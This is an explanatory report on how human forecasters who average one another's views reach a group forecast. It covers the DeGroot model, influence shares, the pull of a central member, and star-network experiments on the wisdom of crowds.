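# Central forecasters and group forecasts: how much they pull the group, and what adaptive weighting can correct

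## How do forecasters who average each other's views reach a group forecast?

A group forecast is the average of several people's forecasts of the same quantity, such as next year's economic growth. Central banks, companies and governments use group forecasts because they are usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast. Members usually read one another's forecasts, attend the same meetings and revise their own forecasts, so the average of the revised forecasts can differ from the average of the first ones. The size of the difference depends on who listens to whom. If many colleagues listen to one member, the whole group can move toward that member's first forecast, an effect this report calls the pull of a central forecaster. Statisticians, sociologists and economists study it with a model in which people repeatedly average the views around them.

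### Why averaging works

The classic example of a group forecast is a competition in which 787 people guessed the dressed weight of an ox. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) reported a median guess of 1,207 pounds against a true weight of 1,198, an error of 0.8 per cent. A century later, *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) corrected some errors in the figures and found that the mean guess matched the ox's weight exactly.

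Such a close match is partly luck, but the mechanism behind it is general. Any forecast is the truth plus an error. Part of that error is random, too high for some people and too low for others. Another part, the bias, may be common to everyone, perhaps because they all work from the same flawed statistic. Averaging shrinks the random part but not the bias. If *n* forecasters share a bias *b* and their independent random errors have a typical size σ, the expected squared error of their mean is *b*² + σ²/*n*. Suppose 25 people forecast growth with random errors of typically one percentage point. The random error of their mean is about 0.2 points. If they also share a bias of half a point upward, the mean has the same bias, and adding more forecasters with that bias would not reduce it.

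Shared error can come from the way people judge as well as from the data they share. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* models judges whose neurons sort evidence imperfectly, and predicts that the crowd's mean will be systematically wrong when the true value is extreme.

On any single question, the squared error of a crowd's mean forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. This identity, which Page named the diversity prediction theorem, explains the gain from averaging. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within* illustrates it with two crowds of three people and a true value of zero. Members of the first crowd err by 12, −14 and 3, and members of the second by 0, −2 and 1. Their average squared errors are 116.33 and 1.67, yet each crowd's mean misses by only a third of a unit, because the variance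 of the first crowd's forecasts offsets nearly all of its average squared error.

Suppose the three members of that wild crowd talk and all adopt their common mean. Each member's error is now much smaller, but the group forecast is unchanged, so convergence alone does not harm a group forecast. The group forecast gets better or worse only if the members converge on a number other than their plain mean, and whether they do depends on the weights they give one another.

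### The DeGroot model

The standard model of this process is named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. John French had described a forerunner in 1956. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), French wanted to describe social power mathematically, meaning a person's ability to control what the group does.

Each member starts with a first forecast and a fixed set of weights, one for every member of the group, themselves included. The weights add up to one. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) likens them to a stack of chips that a person divides between themselves and their peers. A member who keeps the whole stack never changes their mind. Set out in rows, one row per person, the weights form the weight matrix *W*, in which the entry $w_{ij}$ is the weight that member *i*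 gives to member *j*. In each round every member replaces their forecast with the weighted average of everybody's forecasts from the round before:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Then they all do it again with the same weights, which do not respond to how certain anyone is.

Under mild conditions the forecasts settle on a single number. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain why: as long as people disagree, someone with the lowest forecast listens to someone higher, and someone with the highest listens to someone lower, so the range closes. The forecasts converge if a chain of listening runs from every member to every other and at least one member gives some weight to their own current forecast. The exact condition, which *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (2019) sets out, is that some power of the weight matrix has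 a column with no zeros, meaning that after some number of rounds at least one person's first forecast has reached everybody.

The condition can fail in a small, ordinary-looking group. If one person listens only to the others, the others listen only to that person, and nobody gives any weight to their own view, the two sides swap forecasts every round forever.

Golub and Jackson point out that averaging is statistically sound for a single round. If the first forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors, a person who weights each forecast by its precision is following Bayes' rule. By the second round, a neighbour's forecast already contains other people's forecasts, possibly including one's own, but the model's members still treat it as new evidence. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow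 for repetition "persuasion bias". They show that it makes a person's influence depend on how well connected that person is, as well as on how accurate.

### Influence shares

The group settles on a weighted average of its members' first forecasts. A person's influence share is the weight of their first forecast in that average, and the shares sum to one. They depend only on the weight matrix, so an analyst can calculate them before anyone makes a forecast.

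The derivation takes one step. The group ends at the same number whether one starts the clock at the first forecasts or one round later. The shares must therefore give the same total when applied to either set, whatever the first forecasts were, and this requires

$$s_i = \sum_j s_j\,w_{ji}, \qquad \sum_i s_i = 1$$

The row of shares *s* is the left eigenvector of *W* with eigenvalue 1, so multiplying it by *W* gives the same row back. A member's share is the sum of the shares of everyone who listens to them, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives them. The same weight therefore adds more to a member's share when it comes from a more influential listener. Google's PageRank uses a similar calculation to rank web pages.

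Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, a lecture at MIT, solves a case with three people. Ann gives a third of her weight to each of the three. Bob gives half to himself and half to Ann. Carol gives three quarters to herself and a quarter to Bob. (The weights are Wolitzky's, but the names are added.) Ann's share of influence on the group forecast is 3/11, and Bob and Carol have 4/11 each. Only Bob listens to Ann, giving her a half, and only Ann listens to Carol, giving her a third. Carol still has more influence than Ann because she keeps more weight on her own forecast, which gives the others time to move toward it.

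Wolitzky also states that all shares are equal exactly when the weights each member receives, including their own, add up to one, as the weights each member gives do. Equal shares are ideal when everyone's information is equally good. Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, prove this for a yes-or-no question on which each person's independent first signal has the same probability of being right. In that case, no set of weights gives the group a better chance of the right answer than one with equal shares. As a group grows very large, its final forecast approaches the truth even if shares are unequal, as long as the largest share shrinks toward zero.

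### Five forecasters and one centre

In one example, five economists forecast next year's growth. One of them, the central member, exchanges forecasts with the other four, who exchange forecasts only with that member. Network researchers call this a star. The central member first forecasts 4.0% and the others each forecast 2.0%, so the plain mean is 2.4%.

If all five members use equal-neighbour averaging, each gives the same weight to their own forecast and to each neighbour's. The central member hears the other four and so gives each of the five forecasts a weight of one fifth. Each of the others hears only the central member and so weights their own forecast and the central member's at one half each.

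| Round | Central member | Each of the others | Group forecast (plain mean of the five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 3.00 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 2.88 | 2.70 | 2.74 |
| 3 | 2.74 | 2.79 | 2.78 |
| Settled | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.77 |

Each round, the gap between the central member and the rest changes sign and shrinks to three tenths of its previous size, so after three rounds everyone is within a few hundredths of the forecast they converge on.

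The members' shares of the weight give the same end point. If *c* is the central member's share and *o* is the share of each other member, the formula gives *c* = *c*/5 + 4 × *o*/2, so *c* is 2.5 times *o*. Because the five shares sum to one, the central member holds 5/13 of the weight, about 38%, and each of the others holds 2/13. The settled forecast is therefore 5/13 × 4.0 + 8/13 × 2.0 = 2.77. Talking has almost doubled the central member's weight from the one fifth it had in the plain mean, and has raised the group forecast by 0.37 percentage points.

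After one round, the central member forecasts 2.4, the mean of all five first forecasts. If those forecasts were equally good, no better estimate is available. The other four members now each forecast 3.0, which gives half the weight to the central member's own first forecast of 4.0. In the next round, the central member averages these four forecasts with the 2.4 as if they were new opinions, and moves from 2.4 up to 2.88.

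Mossel and Tamuz give a shortcut for this kind of averaging, which holds whenever listening is mutual. A member's share is the size of their neighbourhood, counting themselves, divided by the sum of all the neighbourhood sizes. Here the sizes are 5, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which sum to 13. It makes no difference to a member's share whether their neighbours are well connected, because a well-connected listener has a larger share to pass on but divides it among more people, and the two effects cancel exactly. In the star, each listener adds 1/13 to the share of everyone they hear, including themselves.

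### Being heard and being heeded

The cancellation depends on everyone weighting all their neighbours equally. When people give some neighbours more weight than others, we need to distinguish the communication network, which records who sees whose forecast, from the influence network, which records how much weight each person gives to themselves and to each other person. The communication network is often easy to observe from a mailing list or a seating plan, but the influence network determines where the group forecast ends up.

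Centrality measures how well connected someone is. Degree centrality counts a person's neighbours, while eigenvector centrality also takes account of how connected those neighbours are, how connected their neighbours are, and so on. Which measure to use depends largely on how long people talk. *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2014) proves a version of this for news that people pass on to each neighbour with some fixed probability. It counts how many times news that starts with a given person reaches people. After one round, this count is proportional to that person's degree. After many rounds, it approaches their eigenvector centrality, provided the probability of passing the news on is high enough.

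A forecaster's influence on the group forecast after one round can differ from their influence in the long run. Suppose the chair of a group of five gives half the weight to one adviser's view and half to their own, while the adviser and the other three members each give half to themselves and half to the chair. After one round, the adviser's first forecast accounts for a fifth of the group forecast, the same as in a plain mean. In the long run it accounts for half, even though the chair is the only colleague who listens to the adviser. The chair's first forecast accounts for the other half, and the remaining three members have no influence because nobody else listens to them. As Golub (2026) observes in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, a single link from a highly central person can be enough to make someone highly central.

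For the DeGroot model, the eigenvector has to come from the weight matrix. *Using Gossips to Spread Information* also cautions that the raw list of links gives a different answer. In the five-person star, the central member has four times the degree of any other member, twice the eigenvector centrality computed from the links alone, and two and a half times the influence share. Reading influence directly off a diagram of who talks to whom would therefore rank the members correctly in this case but misjudge how much more influence the central member has.

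Centralization describes how unequally members share centrality across a whole network. The usual index comes from Freeman (1979), *Centrality in social networks*. It is the sum of the differences between the highest centrality in the group and each member's centrality, divided by the largest sum possible in a network of that size. For degree centrality in a group of *n*, the largest sum is (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2), which occurs in a star. The index therefore runs from 0, when everyone is equally central, to 1 for a star. Among networks of five, a circle scores 0, a chain 0.17 and a fork, in which one member has three neighbours, 0.58.

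A score of 1 does not determine the influence shares. In the same star of economists, suppose each outer member puts four fifths of the weight on their own forecast and one fifth on the central member's, while the central member still weights all five equally. Everyone then receives as much weight as they give, so every share is a fifth and the group settles at the simple mean of 2.4%. If the outer members again split their weight evenly between their own forecast and the central member's, and the central member keeps half of the weight and divides the rest equally among the other four, the central share rises to one half and the group settles at 3.0%.

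## How strongly does a central forecaster pull the group?

When the five economists talked, the group forecast moved from 2.4% to 2.77%, toward the central member's first forecast of 4.0%. The averaging rule alone produces this pull.

The pull can make the forecast better or worse. Talking helped if growth turns out to be 3% and hurt if it turns out to be 2%. One miss doesn't establish a bias, because a central member who is too high this year may be too low next year, pulling the group up and then down. The pull becomes a bias only if people in central positions tend to err in one direction, and nothing in the averaging rule implies that they do.

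### The size of the pull

The plain mean gives each of *N* members a weight of 1/*N*, while the settled forecast gives member *i* the influence share $s_i$. The pull is the difference between the two forecasts:

$$\sum_i \left(s_i - \tfrac{1}{N}\right) x_i$$

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi (2009), in *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks*, call $s_i - 1/N$ a member's excess influence. Among the five economists, the central member's is 5/13 − 1/5, or about 0.185. The central member's first forecast was two points above everyone else's, so the pull is 0.185 × 2, or about 0.37 points.

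Under equal-neighbour averaging, the neighbourhood sizes give the central member's share in a star of any size, as they did for the five economists. The central member's neighbourhood contains all *N* people and each of the others has a neighbourhood of two. The sizes sum to *N* + 2(*N* − 1), or 3*N* − 2, so the central member's share is

$$\frac{N}{3N-2}$$

and each of the others has 2/(3*N* − 2). As the group grows, the central share falls toward one third and stays there. Each newcomer adds three to the sum of the neighbourhood sizes: two for their own neighbourhood and one for the central member's. The central member therefore gains a third of whatever each newcomer adds.

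The effective number of forecasters measures how much such unequal weights increase random error. It is the number of equally weighted, independent and equally good forecasters whose mean would have the same random error, and it equals one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Survey statisticians do the same calculation for samples with unequal weights. In a star of 100 people, the squared shares sum to (100² + 99 × 2²)/298², or 0.117, so the effective number is about 8.5.

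| People in the star | Central member's weight in the plain mean | Central member's influence share | Effective number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 38.5% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 10% | 35.7% | 5.8 |
| 25 | 4% | 34.2% | 7.4 |
| 100 | 1% | 33.6% | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 33.4% | 8.95 |

However many people join, the effective number never reaches nine.

The one-third limit depends on how much weight the outer members keep on their own forecasts. *Finite-Time Influence Systems and the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Bullo, Fagnani and Franci, 2019) studies a star whose outer members keep none and adopt the central member's current forecast. The central share is then *N*/(2*N* − 1), which tends to one half, and 100 people are worth only about four. In Golub and Jackson's general formula, if each outer member puts weight *a* on the central member, and the central member puts weight *d* on all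 the others combined, the central share is *a*/(*a* + *d*). The share therefore depends only on the ratio of *a* to *d*. If both weights are 1%, the central member still has half the influence. In a group of 100 whose central member weights everyone equally, the central share falls to the 1% it has in a plain mean only if the outer members put just 1% of their weight on the central member.

These shares describe the forecast the group eventually settles on, and a panel that stops sooner can be further from its plain mean. In the 100-person star under equal-neighbour averaging, the central member's first forecast makes up 1% of the group forecast before anyone talks, 49.5% after one round, 25.7% after two and 37.4% after three. The share then approaches 33.6%. The first round has the largest effect because the other 99 people all move halfway to the central member's forecast at once.

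### Random error or bias

Suppose each first forecast is the truth plus a random error that averages zero. The settled forecast is a weighted average of these first forecasts, with weights that sum to one, so its expected value is also the truth, however unequal the weights. Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, call a process with this property "mean accurate". They show that the DeGroot model is mean accurate, as is a variant in which people stay partly attached to their first opinions. Bullo and colleagues show that the property holds after every round of the DeGroot model, so stopping early does not bias the forecast.

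Centrality still makes the forecast less reliable. When the errors are independent and member *i*'s error has variance $\sigma_i^2$, the variance of the settled forecast is $\sum_i s_i^2\sigma_i^2$. If everyone is equally accurate, this is the variance of one person's error divided by the effective number of forecasters. Suppose 100 economists each have a typical error of one percentage point. Their plain mean has a typical error of 0.10 points, while the settled forecast in a star has a typical error of 0.34 points, and the central member's own error accounts for 96% of its variance. When members differ in accuracy, Razaq and Altafini show that the best shares are proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$, so a central member who is much more accurate than the rest may deserve a large share.

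Writers sometimes call this loss of accuracy a bias. Golub and Jackson, for example, write that a leader's information, weighted heavily enough, "biases the final belief". In their model, though, the leader's error is as random as anyone else's and averages zero, so the group's forecast misses by a lot on any one occasion but not in a consistent direction.

A real bias needs biased members. Let member *i* have a bias $b_i$, meaning an error that recurs from forecast to forecast, on top of the random error. The expected error of the settled forecast is the sum of the biases weighted by the shares. That sum is *N* times the mean of the products $s_i b_i$, and the mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance. Since the average share is 1/*N*,

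$$\sum_i s_i b_i = \bar b + N\,\mathrm{Cov}(s, b)$$

where $\bar b$ is the average individual bias and the covariance runs across the members of the group. The plain mean already has the error $\bar b$, so the covariance term is the bias that talking adds or removes.

If all five economists in the star are half a point too high on average, the covariance is zero and the group forecast is half a point too high both before and after they talk. If only the central member is biased, by one point upward, the average bias is 0.2 points and the settled forecast has an expected error of 5/13, or 0.38, so talking adds 0.18. If the central member is unbiased and the other four are half a point too high, talking lowers the expected error from 0.40 to 0.31.

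Whether a single member's slant causes systematic error depends on whether the panel changes between forecasts. If an organiser forms a new panel each time, and the people who become central are no more likely to lean one way than the other, the covariance term averages zero over the panels and centrality adds only random error. But if a standing panel keeps the same chair, the chair's personal slant enters the forecast every quarter with a third of the weight. This biases that panel even if chairs in general have no common slant.

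Acemoglu and colleagues avoid the distinction by defining the truth in their model as the average of everyone's first views, so any movement away from that average is misinformation. This suits a case in which each person holds one piece of the answer and together they hold all of it. Forecasters' first views seldom average exactly to the truth, so a pull away from their mean may bring the group closer to the truth.

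When links are mutual and everyone uses equal-neighbour averaging, the covariance term equals the covariance between neighbourhood size and bias, divided by the average neighbourhood size. Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues (2019), in *Friendship Paradox Biases Perceptions in Directed Networks*, derived an expression of the same form for Twitter, with the number of followers in place of neighbourhood size. This expression gives the gap between how common a trait is among the accounts people follow and how common it is among all accounts.

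They then measured how common the 1,153 most popular hashtags in their sample looked to users. Of these, 865 were, on average, more common among the accounts a user followed than among all accounts. The gap was largest for #ferguson, which 3.1% of all people had used, compared with an average of 12.1% of the accounts a user followed. Other hashtags, including #oscars, looked rarer than they were because the people using them had fewer followers or had followers who also followed many others. Position and behaviour are therefore correlated in a real network, sometimes strongly and in both directions. Because these data cover hashtags, they leave open whether well-connected forecasters tend to err in the same direction.

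### What happens as the group grows

As a group grows, the random error of its plain mean falls toward zero, but the random error of a star's forecast does not. Golub and Jackson proved which growing groups behave like the plain mean. They considered a sequence of ever larger groups, each of which eventually agrees on a forecast, and showed that the agreed forecast converges on the truth if and only if the largest influence share in the group shrinks toward zero.

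The theorem assumes that the first forecasts are independent, that each is right on average, and that all lie within a fixed range. It also assumes that every member's error variance is at least some positive minimum. Without that minimum, a group could follow a single dominant member and still reach the truth if that member were almost perfectly informed.

The proof uses the fact that the shares sum to one. If the largest share is *m*, the squared shares add up to at least *m*², the leader's own contribution, and at most *m*. If *m* goes to zero as the group grows, so do the variance of the agreed forecast and the chance of a large miss. If *m* stays above some positive level, the leader's random error never averages out. For a group of any fixed size, the same limits put the effective number of forecasters between 1/*m* and 1/*m*². When the largest share is a third, that number is between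 three and nine. It is close to nine in the large star because nobody else there has a sizeable share.

With mutual links and equal weights, the condition for accuracy in large groups is that the largest neighbourhood becomes a negligible fraction of the sum of all neighbourhood sizes. Some networks with very popular members meet this condition. Bullo and colleagues examine a standard model of network growth in which newcomers link to existing members with a probability proportional to the number of links those members already have. The most popular member's neighbourhood grows roughly as the square root of the group's size, so that person's share of the total still shrinks towards zero. If newcomers favour popular members more than proportionally, one person ends up linked to a fixed fraction of the group, and the forecast stays inaccurate however large the group becomes.

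A few people together can cause the same problem. Golub and Jackson call a group prominent if everyone outside it gives it some weight, directly or through intermediaries. They show that large groups reach the truth exactly when, as the whole group grows, no subgroup of limited size keeps receiving at least a fixed amount of weight from everyone else. Suppose the true value is 0, five pundits start at 1, and everybody else starts at 0 but gives the pundits a fifth of their weight. After one round, everyone outside the five is at 0.2. Only the pundits could now bring the others back to 0, and if they had enough influence to do that fully, they would also have had enough to mislead them.

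Where the pundits get their information also matters. Acemoglu and colleagues find that errors spread furthest when "forceful" people, who influence others more than others influence them, get their own information from those they have already influenced. In one of their cases, a leader draws on a small circle and is the only link from that circle to everyone else. All members of the circle then have the same excess influence, even those who never speak to the leader, because the circle's views blend before the leader passes them on.

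A forecaster can have a large influence through intermediaries, and that influence can be hard to see. Golub and Jackson describe a chain in which each person puts most of their weight on the person ahead and a little on the person behind, while the person at the front puts most of theirs on their own forecast. If "most" means 90%, the front person's share of influence approaches 8/9 in a long chain, although only one other person listens to them directly. This influence takes time to build up. Bullo and colleagues simulated a similar chain of 100 people, with weights of two thirds and one third, and the average forecast stayed close to the truth for a number of rounds proportional to the chain's length before drifting to a lasting error.

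They also give an example of the reverse, in which a star is joined by one shared member to an equally large group where everyone hears everyone. With about 200 people in total, the first forecast of the star's central member makes up half of the group forecast after one round but only about 1% in the long run. A panel that revises its forecasts two or three times should therefore worry most about members whom many people follow directly.

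Golub notes that the condition on prominent groups is useful mainly for showing that a network will fail, because attention may reach such a group through any number of intermediaries. Nobody has yet found an exact condition that is easy to check in a network. Golub and Jackson do offer two conditions that together are enough for accuracy: no small group receives vastly more weight than it gives, and no small group ignores nearly everyone else. How fast people agree doesn't show how accurate they will be. Members who all give their entire weight to one colleague agree on that colleague's forecast after a single round, while members who keep nearly all their weight on their own forecasts and spread the rest equally take a long time to agree but end up at the plain mean.

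The theorem does not rule out error from the covariance term. Suppose half of a large group have neighbourhoods of 30 and the other half have neighbourhoods of 10. Nobody has more than one and a half times the average share of influence, so the largest share shrinks toward zero as the group grows. But the better-connected half hold three quarters of the influence. If they are one point too high on average and the others one point too low, the plain mean is unbiased, yet the group settles half a point too high at any size. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion in a model whose members also adjust the weights they give one another. In that model, large groups agree on the truth if all first beliefs are unbiased, and otherwise they generally settle on a mixture of the biased and unbiased members' first beliefs.

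### When one side has more connections

Palermo, Loreto and Cimini (2026), in *Beyond the Wisdom of the Crowd*, study this kind of error in people's perceptions of their own society. Each person in their model has one of two attributes, such as smoker or non-smoker, coded +1 and −1. Everyone tries to judge the population's average, at first knowing only their own attribute. In every round, each person replaces their perception with the average of their neighbours' perceptions, as in the DeGroot model but with no weight on their own view. The network is random, and Palermo and colleagues set the number of links people have within their own group and the probability of links between groups.

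If $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the sizes of the two groups, $k_+$ and $k_-$ their members' average numbers of links within the group, and *p* sets how common links between the groups are, perceptions settle at

$$\mu_\infty = \frac{k_+N_+ - k_-N_-}{k_+N_+ + k_-N_- + 4pN_+N_-}$$

The denominator counts every link twice, once from each end. The numerator is the difference between the two groups' link totals, so links between the groups cancel out. Each attribute therefore counts in proportion to the connections of the people who have it. Since the true average weights everyone equally, the gap between this weighted average and the true one is again *N* times the covariance between influence share and first view.

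In one simulation, 50 people with the attribute +1 had about five links each within their group, 50 people with −1 had about ten, and everyone had about one link to the other group. The true average was 0. The formula gives −0.29, and the network settled at −0.26, as if only 37% of the population had the attribute +1. Polling everybody and averaging the answers would give the same wrong figure.

A bias also appears when the two groups are equally sociable among themselves but differ in size. If 80 smokers and 20 non-smokers each have ten links inside their own group, and 160 links connect the groups, each smoker has two links to non-smokers and each non-smoker has eight links to smokers. Because non-smokers have more links each, the formula puts the perceived share of smokers at 73% instead of 80%. In general, people see the majority as smaller than it is.

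More contact between the groups reduces the bias when it comes from one group being more sociable. In the 50–50 example, raising the links across groups from one to five per person shrinks the error from −0.29 to −0.20. When the bias comes from unequal group sizes, more contact increases it, because each extra link raises the average number of connections more in the small group than in the large one. In both cases, perceptions take longer to settle when there is little contact, and until they do, each group overestimates its own size.

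Palermo and colleagues conclude that network structure alone can distort what people perceive. The distortion arises when connections and attributes are correlated, and their second case shows that this can happen even when neither group is more sociable. Equal-sized and equally connected groups settle on the true average. They also ran the model on friendships among 34 members of a karate club that split in two. Weighting each member's attribute by that member's number of links accurately predicted the perception that members settled on, while their formula for whole groups did not.

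Palermo and colleagues tested the model on survey answers that Lee and colleagues collected from 100 people in Germany, the United States and South Korea, covering 27 combinations of issue and country. Respondents reported their own attribute, how common it was among their acquaintances and how common they thought it was nationwide. Palermo and colleagues predicted the average national estimate in two ways, from the acquaintances alone and from the value at which the model settles given the same answers. They scored each prediction by its squared error relative to the uncertainty in the data, so a score near 1 would mean a good fit. The model scored 4.0 overall and the acquaintances alone 4.8, and the model did better in all three countries. The improvement is small, and both predictions are off by much more than sampling error would explain. Palermo and colleagues suggest that people's own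 cognitive biases may account for the remaining error. The test is indirect because the survey did not record who talks to whom.

Bias of this kind is easier to correct than random error if someone can estimate the network. *Network topology effects on the social circle polls* (2025) simulates election polls that ask voters how their friends will vote, and measures how much less accurate they are than ordinary polls when the network is polarised. It then estimates the polarisation and uses that estimate to adjust the result. In the simulations, the adjusted poll was more accurate than either an ordinary poll or an unadjusted poll of friends.

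## What happened in experiments that gave groups a central member?

The averaging model predicts that a group will move toward its central member's first answer whether that answer is good or bad. Real people might instead ignore the numbers they see, copy them outright, or give them more weight on some questions than on others. Experiments can test the prediction because the experimenter decides who sees whose answers and knows the correct ones.

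### Groups in which everyone heard everyone

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, ran a similar experiment without a central member. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Each student answered each question five times and earned money for every answer within 40% of the truth, with more for closer answers. Between answers, the students saw the group's mean, everyone's individual answers or nothing, depending on the question.

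Seeing other people's answers greatly narrowed the spread of answers, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The students also became more confident, even though the truth now tended to lie nearer the edge of the group's range. In a published comment, Farrell pointed out that individual answers had improved. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) responded in *Reply to Farrell* that the diversity prediction theorem implies this improvement whenever answers converge and the group's error stays the same. They were more worried about a decision-maker who hears from a panel of confident experts and assumes that the truth lies near the middle of their answers.

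The group's error did fall slightly, which Lorenz and colleagues attributed to showing students the ordinary mean. They scored each group by its geometric mean, which averages answers on a logarithmic scale and so gives less weight to huge guesses. On the murder question, the correct answer was 198. The geometric mean of all the first answers was 174, but a few enormous guesses raised the ordinary mean to 838. Students who saw the ordinary mean moved their answers up, which brought the geometric mean closer to the correct answer.

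### A star of forty people

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, recruited 1,360 people online and ran 13 trials. In each trial, 40 people formed a star, with one central person linked to the other 39, and another 40 formed a network in which everyone had four links. The star scores 1 on Freeman's index of centralization, and the four-link network scores 0. In eight control groups of 40, each person worked alone.

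Everyone answered each question three times, with a minute for each answer. After the first and second answers, people in the networks saw the average of their neighbours' latest answers, while the controls saw no one else's answers. Six trials used questions about quantities, such as the calories in a meal or the pennies in a photograph, and the other seven used questions about percentages, such as the share of a crowd wearing hats. Pay ranged from 15 cents for a very rough answer to $2.50 for an exact one, though participants knew only that more accurate answers would earn more.

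To compare questions with different scales, Becker and colleagues divided each error by the standard deviation of all first answers to that question. They also averaged over the questions in each trial, so each group counted once.

| Group | Error of the group mean, first answers | Error after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Four links each | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Controls | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Star, central member on the truth's side of the mean | 0.56 | 0.32 |
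| Star, central member on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The controls hardly changed, so second thoughts alone do not explain the changes in the networks. In the four-link networks, the error fell in 12 of the 13 trials, though by 0.01 or less in three of them. Most of the gain came from the percentage questions, where the error fell by about 0.10 on average, compared with about 0.04 for quantities. If everyone had put the same weight on their own answer, the mean would not have moved. It moved toward the truth because people with accurate first answers revised less, which gave them more influence.

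Becker and colleagues think Lorenz's groups were too small to show such an improvement. In simulations based on the Zurich data, an experiment with groups of 12 had less than a 50% chance of detecting the effect their model predicts, while one with groups of 40 had more than an 80% chance. This makes the Zurich result weak evidence against an improvement, but it does not show that the Zurich groups improved. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, a later reanalysis, points to the spread and shape of the first answers as another reason such experiments disagree.

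### Toward the truth or away from it

For the stars, Becker and colleagues sorted the questions by where the central member's first answer lay. If the group's mean was below the truth, a central member above the mean was on the truth's side. If the central member was also below the mean, moving toward that person would take the group further from the truth. The groups did move toward their central members, so the error fell by 0.24 standard deviations in the first case and rose by 0.17 in the second. (A summary table in the appendix gives larger changes, but its own trial-by-trial figures average to these.)

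A central member can be less accurate than the group and still help it. Suppose the truth is 100, the group's mean is 90 and the central member says 130. The central member is off by 30 and the group by only 10, but if the group moves two fifths of the way toward 130, its mean becomes 106, which is off by 6. If the central member had said 160, moving two fifths of the way would have taken the mean to 118, further from the truth than where it started.

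Such overshooting may be why the results varied. Star groups gave 57 usable answers, excluding two cases in which the central member did not answer in time for the others to see. The error fell in 23 of the 30 answers where the central member was on the truth's side, and rose in 22 of the other 27. Overall, it fell 28 times and rose 29 times. Becker (2018), in a dissertation with the same title as the paper, accordingly concludes that groups with a central member are as likely to get worse as to get better.

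The average change over the 57 was a fall of about 0.05, not far from the 0.07 in the four-link networks when every question counts equally. Results varied more in the stars, where the largest improvement was 0.80 and the largest deterioration 0.57, compared with 0.41 and 0.17 in the four-link networks. This wider spread is the extra random error that the averaging model predicts.

### How much people moved

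Becker and colleagues worked out how much weight people kept on their own answers in each revision. If someone's old answer is $R_{\text{old}}$, the neighbours' average is $\bar R$ and the new answer is $R_{\text{new}}$, the weight that person kept on the old answer is

$$\alpha = \frac{R_{\text{new}} - \bar R}{R_{\text{old}} - \bar R}$$

Someone who first said 400, saw that their neighbours' average was 600 and changed to 474 gave their own estimate a weight of 0.63. In more than 80% of revisions, this weight was between 0 and 1, as the DeGroot model requires. These weights averaged 0.63 in the first revision and 0.74 in the second, so people relied more on their own estimates the second time. In the remaining revisions, people either went past their neighbours' average or moved away from it.

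If all 40 members of a star had kept exactly these average weights, the central member's first answer would have made up about 38% of the group's mean after one revision and 44% after two, up from 2.5% at the start. With further revisions, the share would have approached one half.

The central member's actual pull was probably smaller than 44%. If answers are normally distributed with the spread seen in these groups, a randomly chosen member is about 0.77 standard deviations from the mean, so a 44% share would move the group by about a third of a standard deviation. When the central member was on the wrong side, the group's error rose by only half that amount. Some of the difference may come from accurate members who kept their answers, and some from people who did not revise according to the model.

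Even so, the central member mattered more than anything else Becker and colleagues measured about how people revised. In the four-link networks, the more strongly a group's less accurate members tended to revise more than its accurate ones, the more its mean improved. The correlation between this tendency and the change in error was −0.71. In the stars it was −0.16, which is not distinguishable from zero. Accurate members of a star could keep their answers and still do little to offset a central member whom 39 people were watching.

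The central members usually benefited. Their average error fell from 0.98 to 0.78, because they saw the mean of 39 other answers. Everyone else saw only the central member's latest answer, which still contained much of that person's first guess.

The standard deviation of the answers also fell by similar amounts in the two networks, 42% in the stars and 43% in the four-link networks, compared with 3% among the controls. An organiser who saw only the final answers could not have told from how closely they agreed whether the group had pooled 40 people's views or followed one person.

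### Who gets to be central

Becker and colleagues assigned people to positions at random, so a central member was no more likely than anyone else to be knowledgeable, confident or persuasive. They could therefore attribute the changes to position. Random assignment also sets the covariance between influence and bias to zero on average, so the experiment cannot show whether the people who become central in real groups forecast better than the rest, or whether they tend to be biased in the same direction.

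In these tasks, accuracy on one question, such as counting candies, also barely predicted accuracy on another, such as judging calories. Becker and colleagues found that the average correlation between accuracy on different questions was 0.042 for the quantity questions and 0.029 for the percentage questions. Giving the central place to the best performer on earlier questions would therefore hardly have helped.

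One central member was on the wrong side of the mean on all four questions. If each question were a coin flip, this would happen to about one person in 16, so one case in 13 trials is unsurprising. A run of misses in the same direction would be more informative on a panel of economists, where one member may have a better model or consistently favor optimistic numbers.

The experiment compared only the two extremes of centralization, so Becker and colleagues simulated 40-person groups to cover the levels in between. The gain from accurate people revising less was largest when everyone was equally central, and it persisted with a small amount of centralization. As centralization increased, the result depended increasingly on the most central member's first answer. The experiment's two networks also differed in their number of links, with about twice as many in the four-link network as in the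 star. In simulations, adding links while keeping everyone equally central made little difference.

### Estimates, solutions and forecasts

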